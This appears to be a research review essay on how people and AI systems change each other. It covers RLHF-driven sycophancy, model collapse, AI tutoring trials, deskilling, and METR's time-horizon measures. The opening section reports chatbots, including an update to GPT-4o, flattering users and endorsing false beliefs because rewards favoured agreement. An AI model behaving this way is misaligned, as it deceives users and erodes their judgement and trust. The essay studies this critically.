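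People also change AI systems, both by choosing which to use and by rating their answers. When companies train a chatbot on people's ratings, they often use a "reward model", software that predicts which of two answers a rater would prefer and scores the chatbot's answers accordingly. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the chatbot learns to agree. Researchers call this sycophancy, meaning that a model endorses what the user believes even when it is false.

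In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain how training can turn a slight preference into a strong tendency. Their idealised version of training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is how strongly training favours higher-reward answers, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake half the time and otherwise corrects it, and agreeing earns one more point of reward. After training, it agrees 73 per cent of the time with *β* = 1 and 88 per cent with *β* = 2. A model that was already reliable on the question, and agreed with the mistake only 1 per cent of the time, would still agree less than 3 per cent of the time after training with *β* = 1.

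Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers then made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. So training on ratings often makes a model more truthful, and does harm mainly where the ratings are skewed towards agreement. This skew can arise even if raters don't enjoy flattery, because some may share the user's mistake.

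On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT flatter users, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably helped weaken the signal that had held sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the company released it because the users who tried it liked it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

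Flattery also changes the people who receive it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51 per cent of 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Newer models may behave differently.

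In one of the team's three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering chatbot or a more candid one. Those who talked to the flattering one became about 25 per cent more convinced that they were right and about 10 per cent less willing to make amends. Across the experiments, people also trusted the flattering answers more and were more inclined to use the model again. Unlike in Glickman and Sharot's experiment, it made no difference whether people believed the advice came from AI or a person. Perhaps people examine the source less closely when they are told they were right.

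This loop can sustain itself without anyone intending it. Flattery makes users more confident, they reward it with good ratings and repeat visits, and the company trains the next model on those signals. Dohnány et al. argue that a similar loop can form over many conversations, in which a chatbot's agreeableness and a vulnerable person's biases reinforce each other, in extreme cases to the point of psychiatric illness. Shapira et al. propose that companies can break the loop by reducing a model's reward in training when it agrees with a user's false belief. This requires software that reliably detects such agreement, which is hard when the user only implies the belief.

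### AI text can degrade the next model

AI systems also learn from each other's writing, because much of the text that developers collect now comes from AI. In 2024, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, drew wide attention to how this can degrade models. It described an early stage, in which models lose the rare parts of the original data, and a late stage, in which their output becomes narrow and no longer resembles that data.

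A simple calculation shows how the early stage can happen. Suppose that one in every 1,000 sentences people write contains a certain dialect word, and that a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. The chance that none of them contains the word is 37 per cent. In that case, a successor trained only on those sentences could not learn the word, and neither could any later model in the chain. Common words last much longer, so the average sentence may look fine while the language is losing variety.

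The usual reply is that developers keep their human data. According to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), Gerstgrasser and colleagues, among others, found in 2024 that models can avoid collapse if developers add AI text to the original data instead of replacing it. If developers start with a million human texts and add a million AI texts in each round, only a tenth of the collection is human after nine rounds, but it still contains the dialect word. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) points out that a fixed share of human data is enough to prevent collapse but is not always necessary.

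Later work has qualified this reply without overturning it. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data protects mathematically well-behaved models, but that some models collapse anyway. For developers who collect fresh human data in every round, *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) derives how much weight they must give that data to prevent collapse. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable in a simple statistical model when AI data fully replaces human data, and finds that keeping even 1 per cent of real data changes the outcome.

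Others are more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that a model can stop improving as its training data grows if as little as 0.1 per cent of that data is AI-generated, and the survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (August 2026) warns that recovery from collapse is nearly impossible. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as collapse, since it is much less serious for a model to stop improving than for its output to become useless. The proofs also tend to assume that nobody checks the AI data. Developers can discard code that fails its tests or a proof that contains an error, which would lower *a* in the toy calculation, but they have no such test for whether an essay is original or a dialect is still in use.

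Keeping human text in training data works best if people keep writing and speaking independently of AI. Yakura and colleagues argue that human language can no longer serve as an independent anchor, because people now pick up the models' habits even when they speak unaided. Text from before November 2022 is free of ChatGPT's influence, but it becomes more dated every year. New human text will carry some of the models' habits back into training, though the decline in the use of "delve" suggests that people drop such habits once they notice them.

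## Does using AI make people more capable or less?

AI usually improves people's work while they are using it. In one experiment that Yao (2026) reviews in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, programmers with an AI assistant finished a task 55.8 per cent faster than programmers without one. But the person and the tool produce such a gain together. To learn whether AI has made someone more capable, researchers have to test the person again without it, which most productivity studies don't do.

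### Better practice, worse exams

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested how practising mathematics with AI affected pupils' later performance without it, in an experiment with roughly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Some pupils practised with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, through an ordinary chat window. Others used a version of GPT-4 that gave hints, and the rest had only their books and notes. Pupils with the chat window scored 48 per cent higher in practice than those without AI, but 17 per cent lower in a later exam that everyone took without AI. Pupils who got hints scored 127 per cent higher in practice than those without AI, and about the same in the exam as those who had practised without it.

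Practice scores did not reliably show how much pupils had learned in either AI group. The hints prevented the harm, but pupils who received them learned no more than they would have from ordinary practice. The experiment covered only a few lessons at one school, and GPT-4 is now an old model. A newer one would make fewer mistakes, so pupils might copy from it even more.

Much of the research on AI in education does not separate the two kinds of score. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports that all 39 meta-analyses of AI in education, each pooling the results of many studies, found substantial benefits. Patrick O'Neill, a community college professor, audited 14 of them and found serious flaws, including that some of the underlying studies did not measure what AI added to learning. In one, nursing students who studied for three hours a week with an instructor using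 AI did better than students who had no study sessions. O'Neill also found that two-thirds of journals' calls for papers on the subject invited research on AI's benefits. The number of positive studies is therefore weak evidence of a benefit, and a few large randomised trials provide stronger evidence.

### Four trials of AI tutors

Results from four such trials came out in 2026, and they conflict. Education researchers usually give effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations moves a pupil from the middle of the group to ahead of about 60 per cent of it.

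Google and its partner Fab AI ran an eight-week trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 pupils at 12 schools. They randomly assigned 48 mathematics classrooms to carry on as usual or to use Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot designed to build understanding. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, reports that Gemini asked guiding questions in 76 per cent of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2 per cent of cases. Teachers planned the lessons and led the discussions. The share of pupils' questions that only asked for a solution fell from 25 per cent in the first week to 10 per cent in the last.

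Google equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. That figure is large partly because typical progress in low- and middle-income countries is slow, only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year by Google's own figures. Pupils who were already stronger at mathematics gained most. The company was testing its own product, and the trial was too short to show whether the gains would last. Some of the benefit may also have come from the new lessons and the way teachers ran them, because the trial tested these together with the product.

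In the much longer Tennessee trial, reported in *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed pupils who were behind in mathematics at 18 middle schools over two school years. Within each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three year groups to practise on the website Khan Academy during existing remedial sessions. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, was one click away and was instructed to coach pupils rather than give them answers. The programme raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without the tutor.

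Pupils hardly used Khanmigo for tutoring. Nearly all tried it, but the median pupil sent it a message in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Just 14.5 per cent of all messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos and Low paraphrase one pupil as saying they asked for the answer because they had already got the problem wrong and saw no point in redoing it. Many pupils in the comparison group were using other practice software, so the trial can't isolate Khanmigo's effect.

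University of Maryland students got lower grades when they had access to an AI assistant on their course websites. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, covers 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in the autumn of 2025. The researchers randomly chose half of the instructors to add the assistant to their websites (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). Among sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 36th. It also lowered participation in online course activities by 0.90 standard deviations. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university. Across all the courses, the estimated loss was 0.29 standard deviations, but the evidence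 for it was weaker.

In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, the education researcher Bartanen (2026) points out that only about 15 per cent of the students with access ever used the assistant. If the whole effect came through those students, their grades must have fallen by an average of about 1.9 standard deviations (0.29 divided by 0.15), enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3 per cent. Such a large effect is hard to believe when 40 per cent of users opened the assistant only once. Perhaps the official assistant encouraged students to use other chatbots, or instructors who had it taught or graded differently. With only 30 instructors, chance differences between them could also account for some of the gap. The trial is good evidence that offering an assistant did not help, but much weaker evidence that using it lowered grades.

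Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) found a gain in learning in a larger university trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. They asked instructors to design AI tools for their own courses, then randomly chose which classes would introduce them at once and which would wait a term. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Some instructors built coaches that answered questions with questions, and others built simulated clients for students to interview. In supervised exams without AI, classes that had used the tools scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the waiting classes, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.59.

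Li and colleagues dropped ten course offerings whose exams might have let students use AI. The exclusion was sensible, since otherwise they would have measured performance with AI, but it was unplanned, and choices made after a trial has begun deserve some caution. The instructors had also volunteered, and reluctant ones might do less well.

| Trial | What the AI did | How much students used it | Effect (standard deviations) |
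|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, eight weeks | Mostly asked guiding questions | 15 hours on average | +0.26 |
| Tennessee, two school years | Coached without giving answers | The median pupil sent messages on a third of practice days | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| Maryland, one semester | Gave direct answers in most classes | About 15 per cent ever used it | −0.37 among sections of the same course |
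| 19 universities, three semesters | Varied by class; most designs asked for an attempt first | Some students a lot, others once | +0.32 |

### Why the results differ

The most popular explanation is that whether AI helps or harms students depends on whether they still do the thinking themselves. The Turkish experiment supports this directly, because the same model harmed students in one form but not the other. At Maryland, only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in its tutoring mode, which guides students towards an answer. Nearly three-quarters of students' requests there were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1 per cent were for feedback on their own work.

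Yet Khanmigo also withheld answers, and it seems to have added little because pupils ignored it. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI reading tutor in American elementary schools. Nearly half the children left to use it alone never did, and the others averaged a few minutes a week. Giving children a human tutor to encourage them increased use, but according to Oreopoulos and Low it did not raise achievement. In Sierra Leone, by contrast, pupils used Gemini as part of the lesson. Google's *Empowering African students and teachers with AI* reports that the average pupil spent 15 hours with it, more than the 12 hours requested of teachers.

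AI can teach well when students actually use it. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned people preparing for the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. It found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring. The AI tutors saw each student's earlier mistakes but not the final test questions, so they could not simply teach the answers.

Students who badly want to learn may not need AI to withhold help. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students a textbook and paid them according to their exam scores. Some could also use an AI tutor freely, while others could use it only after reading on their own. Access to the tutor raised scores on a test without AI by 0.23 standard deviations. Free access worked better than delayed access, which suggests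 that students don't always need to struggle before they get help. These students had a reason to understand the text themselves, which the Turkish pupils may have lacked during practice.

How teachers use AI also matters. In the successful trials in Sierra Leone and at the 19 universities, teachers decided what the AI was for. But when teachers use AI to save themselves work, it can undermine learning, according to one of the earliest randomised trials of AI in teaching, which Barshay (2026) reports in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*. Students in the trial also called the AI-assisted classes less interesting, less enjoyable and less important.

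Students in every group of a university trial can use a chatbot at home, so these trials rarely compare AI with no AI. Li and colleagues required each instructor's design to go beyond what students were already doing with AI, so their gain of 0.32 is relative to ordinary, unguided use. If unguided use had been lowering exam scores, some of that gain could be a recovery of what students had lost. Trials like these can't show whether students as a whole know more or less than they did before ChatGPT. Answering that question requires population-wide test scores.

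### Learning a skill and keeping one

At work, AI can keep a beginner from learning a skill or cause an expert to lose one. Strictly speaking, only the expert's loss is deskilling, but an employer may not notice the difference until the AI is unavailable.

Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, ran a randomised trial on programmers learning something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 mostly junior software engineers completed two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the others had only the documentation and web search. The AI group did not work significantly faster, and in a quiz straight afterwards it averaged about 50 per cent, against about 65 for the others, according to The Decoder. The gap was widest, according to Engineer's Codex, on debugging (finding faults in code),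 a skill these engineers would need to check an AI's work.

Scores varied widely around the average. Engineers who used the assistant to ask about concepts scored 65 per cent or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 per cent, according to InfoQ (2026). But the engineers chose how to use it, and the more curious or more able ones may have asked better questions. The trial also covered only one library in one short session, so it can't show whether those who had the assistant write the code would have caught up with more practice.

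The best-known evidence of deskilling among experts comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. In procedures done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, 28.4 per cent of the time before the centres adopted it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than randomising anyone, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall. If AI was responsible, it weakened the doctors' skills within a few months.

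Using AI can also make people better at working without it. Yao describes a call centre where an AI assistant suggested replies to staff. During outages, workers who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before using it, perhaps because its suggestions had shown them how good agents answer common questions. By contrast, a doctor who looks where software has drawn a box may learn less about where to look next time.

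A trial with patent lawyers found that the same AI tool affected people differently. Autor and colleagues randomised access to AI drafting software among 133 lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. On a later task without AI, lawyers who had used the software beat those who had not by 0.32 standard deviations, according to the newsletter The Signal. The advantage was 0.45 for senior lawyers. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but more of them did well and more did badly, which Autor and colleagues take to mean that AI sped up learning for some and replaced it for others. Google had an interest in the trial, and the registered design, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, made the AI group twice as large as the group without AI, partly to serve "Google product user acquisition goals".

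Seniors may have gained because they already knew what a good patent application looks like and could learn from the AI's better ideas while rejecting its bad ones. If so, AI is most useful to people who learned their trade before it arrived. Junior staff also risk losing the work that would have made them senior. A 2019 study that Yao cites found that when hospitals introduced surgical robots, the surgeon at the console could do more alone and needed the trainee less. Trainees lost practice through no choice of their own, and some had to find other ways to learn.

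Losing these skills matters because AI is sometimes unavailable or wrong, and people need them most when it is wrong. In another study that Yao cites, doctors who received incorrect AI advice made more wrong diagnoses than doctors who received no AI advice, whether they were experienced radiologists or novices.

### When a person and an AI work together

People who can no longer match AI may not improve its results by working with it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two. It tended to beat both when the people were stronger than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Combining them also worked better for creating things, such as text or images, than for making decisions.

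An example shows why. Suppose an AI system answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 80 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree on 26 questions, and the AI is right on 18 of those. If the person settles the disagreements by tossing a coin, the pair gets 85 right, which is better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. To beat the AI, the person has to settle more than 69 per cent of the disagreements correctly. If the AI improves to 99 out of 100, that figure rises to 96 per cent, so the person may have almost no chance of helping even if their own skill hasn't declined.

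A newer experiment with about 100 law students is consistent with this. Four professors at the University of Minnesota had some students use Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start and others use it only as a final editor, as Midwest Frontier AI describes. Students who had used AI to draft a first memo did better on a following task in which nobody had it, the result that Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* led with. But when everyone used AI to revise a later memo, the weaker memos improved and the stronger ones got worse, so the best students would have done better to reject more of its changes.

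AI can make people more capable by letting them attempt work they would not otherwise have tried. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports a survey of 331 software developers at Microsoft, who were asked what AI let them do that they could not do before. About 45 per cent described doing familiar work faster, and 36.9 per cent described work previously beyond their reach. A further 12.4 per cent had taken on new kinds of work, such as building and directing AI agents. These results are self-reported by employees of a company that sells AI, and they concern what developers can do while using it. Still, many said they had learned new skills along the way. They had also written down standards and know-how they had previously kept in their heads, so that AI could follow them, which is co-evolution in the loose sense.

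Choudhuri observes that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so developers have to judge it. This division of labour, similar to one that chess players once relied on, lasts only while people judge better than AI does.

### Chess, Go and mathematics

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but for some years afterwards the strongest chess came from people and programs playing together. In a 2005 tournament open to any combination of the two, a pair of American amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited the way they worked with the programs, since they knew how to probe each one's analysis and which to trust when their recommendations differed. As the programs improved, this skill lost its value, and a person who overrules a top program today will nearly always make the move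 worse. Licklider had expected human-machine symbiosis in general to be a temporary stage like this.

Chess players who trained with computers got better at playing without them. In a 2023 study that Yao describes, this training raised players' Elo ratings, the usual measure of strength relative to other players, by roughly 11 points a year. A player who improved at that rate for ten years could expect to score about 65 per cent against an opponent of their former strength. Most of the gains went to lower-rated players, and those at world-championship level did not improve. Yao notes that the computer replaced the opponent rather than the player's own effort, and that tournaments ban computers. Players therefore always had a reason to learn the moves for themselves.

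Even professional Go players improved. Shin and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves made by professionals between 1950 and 2021, using a program stronger than any person to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chances of winning. The quality of play changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position, and these moves tended to be better.

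Some of the improvement may be memorisation, since players can learn a program's usual openings by heart. The measure also relies on a program to judge which moves are good, and programs have blind spots, as amateurs showed when they used FAR AI's method to beat strong Go programs. Even so, professionals play without help, so the gain was in unaided ability. The gain came after machines had overtaken them, which suggests that people can keep learning from AI when they no longer contribute to its results.

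People play and watch Go and chess because other people are playing, so a stronger machine doesn't make the human game pointless. Most work lacks this advantage, and mathematicians are now finding out how far it applies to proofs. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accepted that AI can now solve major problems. They objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Mathematicians can publish a machine's proof without being able to produce or explain it, while chess masters who study a computer's games still have to play their own games without help.

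The declaration doesn't show that mathematicians understand less than they did. A more immediate worry is that fewer people will become mathematicians. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70 per cent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. The survey measured expectations rather than departures, and worried people may have been more likely to respond. But if many do leave, mathematics could lose expertise even if AI makes those who stay more capable.

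STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has begun to test whether authors understand their papers. According to its programme committee, AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, authors may use AI but can submit no more than five papers, and each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions each, and the public list for 2027 had 1,665 in November 2026. An author could rehearse a video without understanding much, so live questions would be a harder test. Under the rule, authors are still expected to show that they understand their work, even when the proof is correct.

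### Four phases of delegation

Xu Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human Evolution Should be Treated as a Goal in Human-AI Co-Evolution* that AI developers, too, should treat people's growth as an aim in itself, and not just a means to better AI. They use "human evolution" to mean people learning to use AI well as it advances, rather than genetic change. They divide AI use into four phases by how much people delegate, and describe what each phase demands of people.

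In the "tool" phase, AI answers questions and people still do the work, so they need critical thinking to judge the answers. In the "assistant" phase, AI drafts pieces of work that a person checks and assembles, which takes enough expertise to tell a good piece from a bad one. AI becomes an "executor" when a person hands over a whole task, such as converting a large program to another language. The person then has to monitor both the AI's progress and how well they understand it. The "organisation" phase has mostly not happened yet. In it, one AI agent would assign work to many others and review it. People would set the rules beforehand, so they would need to understand how the whole system behaves.

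If human growth were only a means to better AI, the reason to invest in it would disappear once AI no longer needed human help. The chess amateurs' skill at managing programs became worthless this way. Treating growth as a goal in itself gives a reason to keep teaching people even then, just as schools teach children to run although cars are faster. Those who care only about results may not accept that reason, but they still need people who can tell when AI has gone wrong, at least until something else can do so reliably.

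Each phase also requires more demanding judgement while removing some of the practice that builds it. People have usually learned to check code by writing and fixing it, and in Shen and Tamkin's trial the engineers with AI fell furthest behind on debugging. Someone who starts in the executor phase may never acquire the expertise that the assistant phase required. The senior patent lawyers, however, already had their expertise and became more capable by delegating.

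### Which conditions go with gain and which with loss

Of the conditions under which AI helps people learn, the best supported is that the learner keeps making the effort. Bastani and colleagues tested this in a randomised comparison of hints with a chat window, and Shen and Tamkin's results point the same way. Withholding answers is one way to preserve effort, but Fischer and colleagues' students kept it up with free access. The timing of help also matters. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a small classroom experiment that an AI tutor's value depends on a structure that turns mistakes into chances to learn, though the gains on a later test were only marginally significant.

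Some people may keep making the effort because they expect to have to perform without AI. Yao looked for evidence of this among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, between 2018 and 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so the study relied on possible signs of it, such as solving more problems on the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, ordinary users who showed these signs more strongly improved more slowly, by about 6 per cent of the average gain in rating. Users who had reached one of two elite contests that ban AI showed no clear slowdown. Among newer entrants to one of those contests, teams scored higher when their members' signs of AI use had increased more.

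Yao interprets this as a sign that qualifying rounds without AI select people who practise with it over those who have it do the practice for them. But programmers also solve more problems on the first attempt as they get better, with or without AI, which may be a simpler explanation. The Codeforces evidence is therefore suggestive at most. It is consistent with chess and Go, where players train with machines and compete without them.

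People are most likely to lose skills when they hand over the step they need to learn, or when they are experts who use AI routinely and seldom work without it. Prior expertise seems to protect people who hand over such a step, as with the senior patent lawyers, but it doesn't necessarily protect those who use AI routinely, as with the Polish doctors. When students barely use the AI, as in Tennessee, access alone does little to improve or harm their ability.

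Preserving a skill can mean worse or slower work now. A hospital could keep its doctors in practice by having them do some colonoscopies without AI, but if the AI helps find growths, the doctors would be more likely to miss them in those patients. A law firm that makes junior staff draft without AI gets slower work from them and may lose them to a competitor once they are trained. Banning computers in chess has no such drawback because people come for the unaided game, whereas most employers are paying for the result.

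## How fast are the two moving apart, and what do forecasters expect?

AI systems become much better at their work in a year. Few people do, though they can keep a skill by practising it. It is hard to say how quickly the gap is growing, because the usual measures of AI progress and human ability have little in common. The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, introduced in 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

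### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt a set of tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. It defines a task's length as the average time taken by the people who complete it. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and software scores the attempts. From these scores METR estimates how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

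A simple version of METR's curve is

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls with length. Suppose that *h* is 27 hours and *b* is 1. The model then has an 80 per cent chance on tasks of just under 7 hours, 50 per cent at 27 hours and 20 per cent at 108 hours. But it reaches 99 per cent only on tasks shorter than about 16 minutes. A model with a long horizon can therefore still fail at short tasks too often for anyone to leave it unchecked.

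The horizon describes how hard a task is, and an agent usually finishes the task much faster than a person would. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks at its horizon, rather than being even on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also warns that the people it timed were new to each task, as a freelancer would be, and that an employee who knew the project would finish sooner.

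### Tenfold growth in a year

When Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure in March 2025, the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. It estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The models also usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

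A doubling time of 3.6 months means roughly tenfold growth each year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). If the trend held, 27 hours would become about 270 hours by late 2027, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. This projection depends heavily on which past period it is based on. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives three other doubling times, depending on the models included.

| Models counted | Doubling time | Growth in a year | What 27 hours would become |
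|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times | About 100 hours |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | About 190 hours |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | About 460 hours |
| METR's estimate of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times | About 270 hours |

The two headline horizons imply yet another rate, a doubling every four months or slightly more. The horizon rose from one hour to 27 hours in about 20 months, which is 4.75 doublings. METR fits its trend to many models, not just two, and it changed the tasks during that time.

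Growth could slow for several reasons. Much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, a stage of training that favours high-scoring answers. Companies have expanded its share of their computing budgets from a small base, but that share can't keep multiplying once it is large. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks. Governments or companies could also slow development on purpose.

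Growth could also speed up, because very long tasks may not be much harder than moderately long ones. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that several people can't usefully split a typical one-hour bug fix, but they can divide a month-long software project quite naturally. AI agents that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might therefore be able to take on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly could take two months. But agents might still get surprisingly far by patiently doing the paperwork involved.

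### How far to trust the numbers

Long tasks take a lot of expert time to measure. Of the 31 tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* that take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of expert work. If the tasks were 270 hours long, it would take 27,000 hours, or more than 13 working years, and the models would have improved before anyone finished.

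The uncertainty is therefore large. In early 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Changing the statistical method has smaller effects. For instance, in METR's review of its modelling assumptions (2026), capping tasks at eight hours reduced 50 per cent horizons by 10 to 15 per cent.

Errors in the time horizon matter more for judging what AI can do today than for forecasting when it will reach a given level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At METR's current rate of growth, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months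 of progress.

However, equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the growth between 2023 and 2025 look more impressive than it was, but it can't explain the growth since then, because the leading models were already past 30 minutes.

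### Real work is less tidy

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and answers that software can mark, while most jobs have neither. For its November update, METR added tasks that depend more on judgement, and the models did worse on them. The models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to remain a "normal" technology, was not surprised. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are nevertheless improving on tasks that are hard to score.

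Epoch AI tested six models, including the two strongest on its own capability index, on tasks from its staff's real work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The same generation of models has solved major problems in mathematics, so the shortfall isn't a general lack of intelligence. An employee also has to know what a colleague meant and what the organisation cares about.

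In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Naam (2026) makes the strongest case that benchmarks mislead. Naam compared projections of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on AI's performance in their own research. The projected horizon for September 2026 was 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which work out to about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam matched projections to the specific models the companies had used, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections did.

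These figures require 80 per cent success, and the 26.7 hours is Naam's extrapolation, not a METR measurement. Employees' requests may also be vague or impossible, in which case a failure is weak evidence about the model. But even if the exact ratio is wrong, a model with a 27-hour horizon on tidy tasks can still fail often on short, untidy ones. Human judgement therefore still has some value in ordinary offices, even where the benchmark suggests that AI has overtaken it.

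### What has happened to human ability

Human test scores change far more slowly, and sometimes they fall. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs an international test of 15-year-olds called PISA. Between 2018 and 2022, its members' average score fell by about 15 points in mathematics and 10 in reading, and barely changed in science. The OECD treats 20 points as roughly a year of schooling, so the fall in mathematics was equivalent to about nine months of schooling.

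Nearly all the pupils sat the test before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so AI chatbots did not cause this decline. Average scores in reading and science had begun to fall about a decade earlier. The pandemic then closed schools, but countries with shorter closures did not clearly do better.

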